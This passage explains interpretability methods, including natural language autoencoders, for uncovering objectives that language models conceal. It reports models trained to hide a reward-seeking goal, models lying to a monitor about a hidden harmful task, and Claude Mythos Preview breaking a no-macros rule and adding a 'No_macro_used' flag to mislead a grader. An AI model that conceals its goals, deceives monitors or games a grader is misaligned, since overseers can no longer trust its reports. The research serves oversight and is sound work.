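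The lens has limits that matter for objectives. It can list only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, and the list does not show how the model relates them, for example when "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model.

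### An objective that a model conceals

When the test model with the reward objective began to answer ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", its J-space contained "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared in a version that never had the objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the test model. So a concept connected with the objective was in the part of the activations that a model can report, although the model had been trained not to disclose it.

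The words alone do not show that the model is pursuing a score at that moment, because "reward" could be there as a fact the model knows about itself. Inferring an objective from an active concept requires evidence that the concept affects different behaviours as the objective would.

A model may also know its objective and lie about it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) tested models whose objective was in their instructions, so their access to it was not in doubt. Li told the models to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside the user's task without letting a monitor catch them, then questioned them. The detection score, which combines how many hidden objectives the questioning finds with how often its accusations are right, was 0 for the ordinary models because they lied. Li then trained models on simple quiz questions to admit factual errors when asked. The score rose to 0.98, and the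 models disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details of their hidden objectives. A model's denial that it has an objective can therefore come from unwillingness to report it, just as Gemma's trained reluctance led it to deny steering. Without the training to admit mistakes, the models' denials did not show whether they were unwilling to report the objective or unaware of it.

### Natural language autoencoders as an outside check

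Because a model can be mistaken or dishonest about itself, it helps to have a description of its activations that does not depend on its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed one, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

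‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report quality as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can achieve a low reconstruction error without being readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers also checked whether the descriptions carried information in a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

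A model answering a question about itself can reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions, and it may answer deceptively. The verbaliser receives only one activation, without the conversation, and its training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct that activation. It is not fully independent of the model it describes, because it began as a copy of that model.

During tests, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. The autoencoder's descriptions described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

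The researchers also tested whether a description captures something that affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward for even numbers did appear in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions into vectors with the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the effect must have come through the model's representation of what the prompt rewarded. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

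Finding the reward-seeking test model's objective was a harder task for the tool, because the investigator did not know what to look for. The investigator, itself a language model, could talk to the test model and read the descriptions, but had no access to the training data. It could work out that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, sometimes from descriptions that mentioned the invented Oxford study. Investigators given sparse autoencoder features instead found one for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so they had evidence of a habit but not of the objective behind it. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions revealed the objective only when it was trained on a layer near the middle of the model. Descriptions from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the reward models.

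The descriptions can be confabulated too. When the researchers checked them against the text the model had been reading, a substantial share of the factual claims were false, and more training did not reduce that share. For example, a description of an article on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. This check works only for claims about the text. It can't test a claim such as "the model wants to mislead the grader", so the researchers look for support from other methods, such as steering.

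Steering is also a way to test the autoencoder. When the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards the idea that it was in a test, the descriptions mentioned tests more often on all six sets of tasks, and steering away had the opposite effect. This suggests that the descriptions can reflect a steered concept, but Golden Gate Claude could also name the concept that Anthropic had clamped. A better test of what the descriptions add would use one of Kocielnik and colleagues' mixed vectors, which make a model take more risks while it calls itself cautious, and check whether the descriptions match what the model does or what it says about itself.
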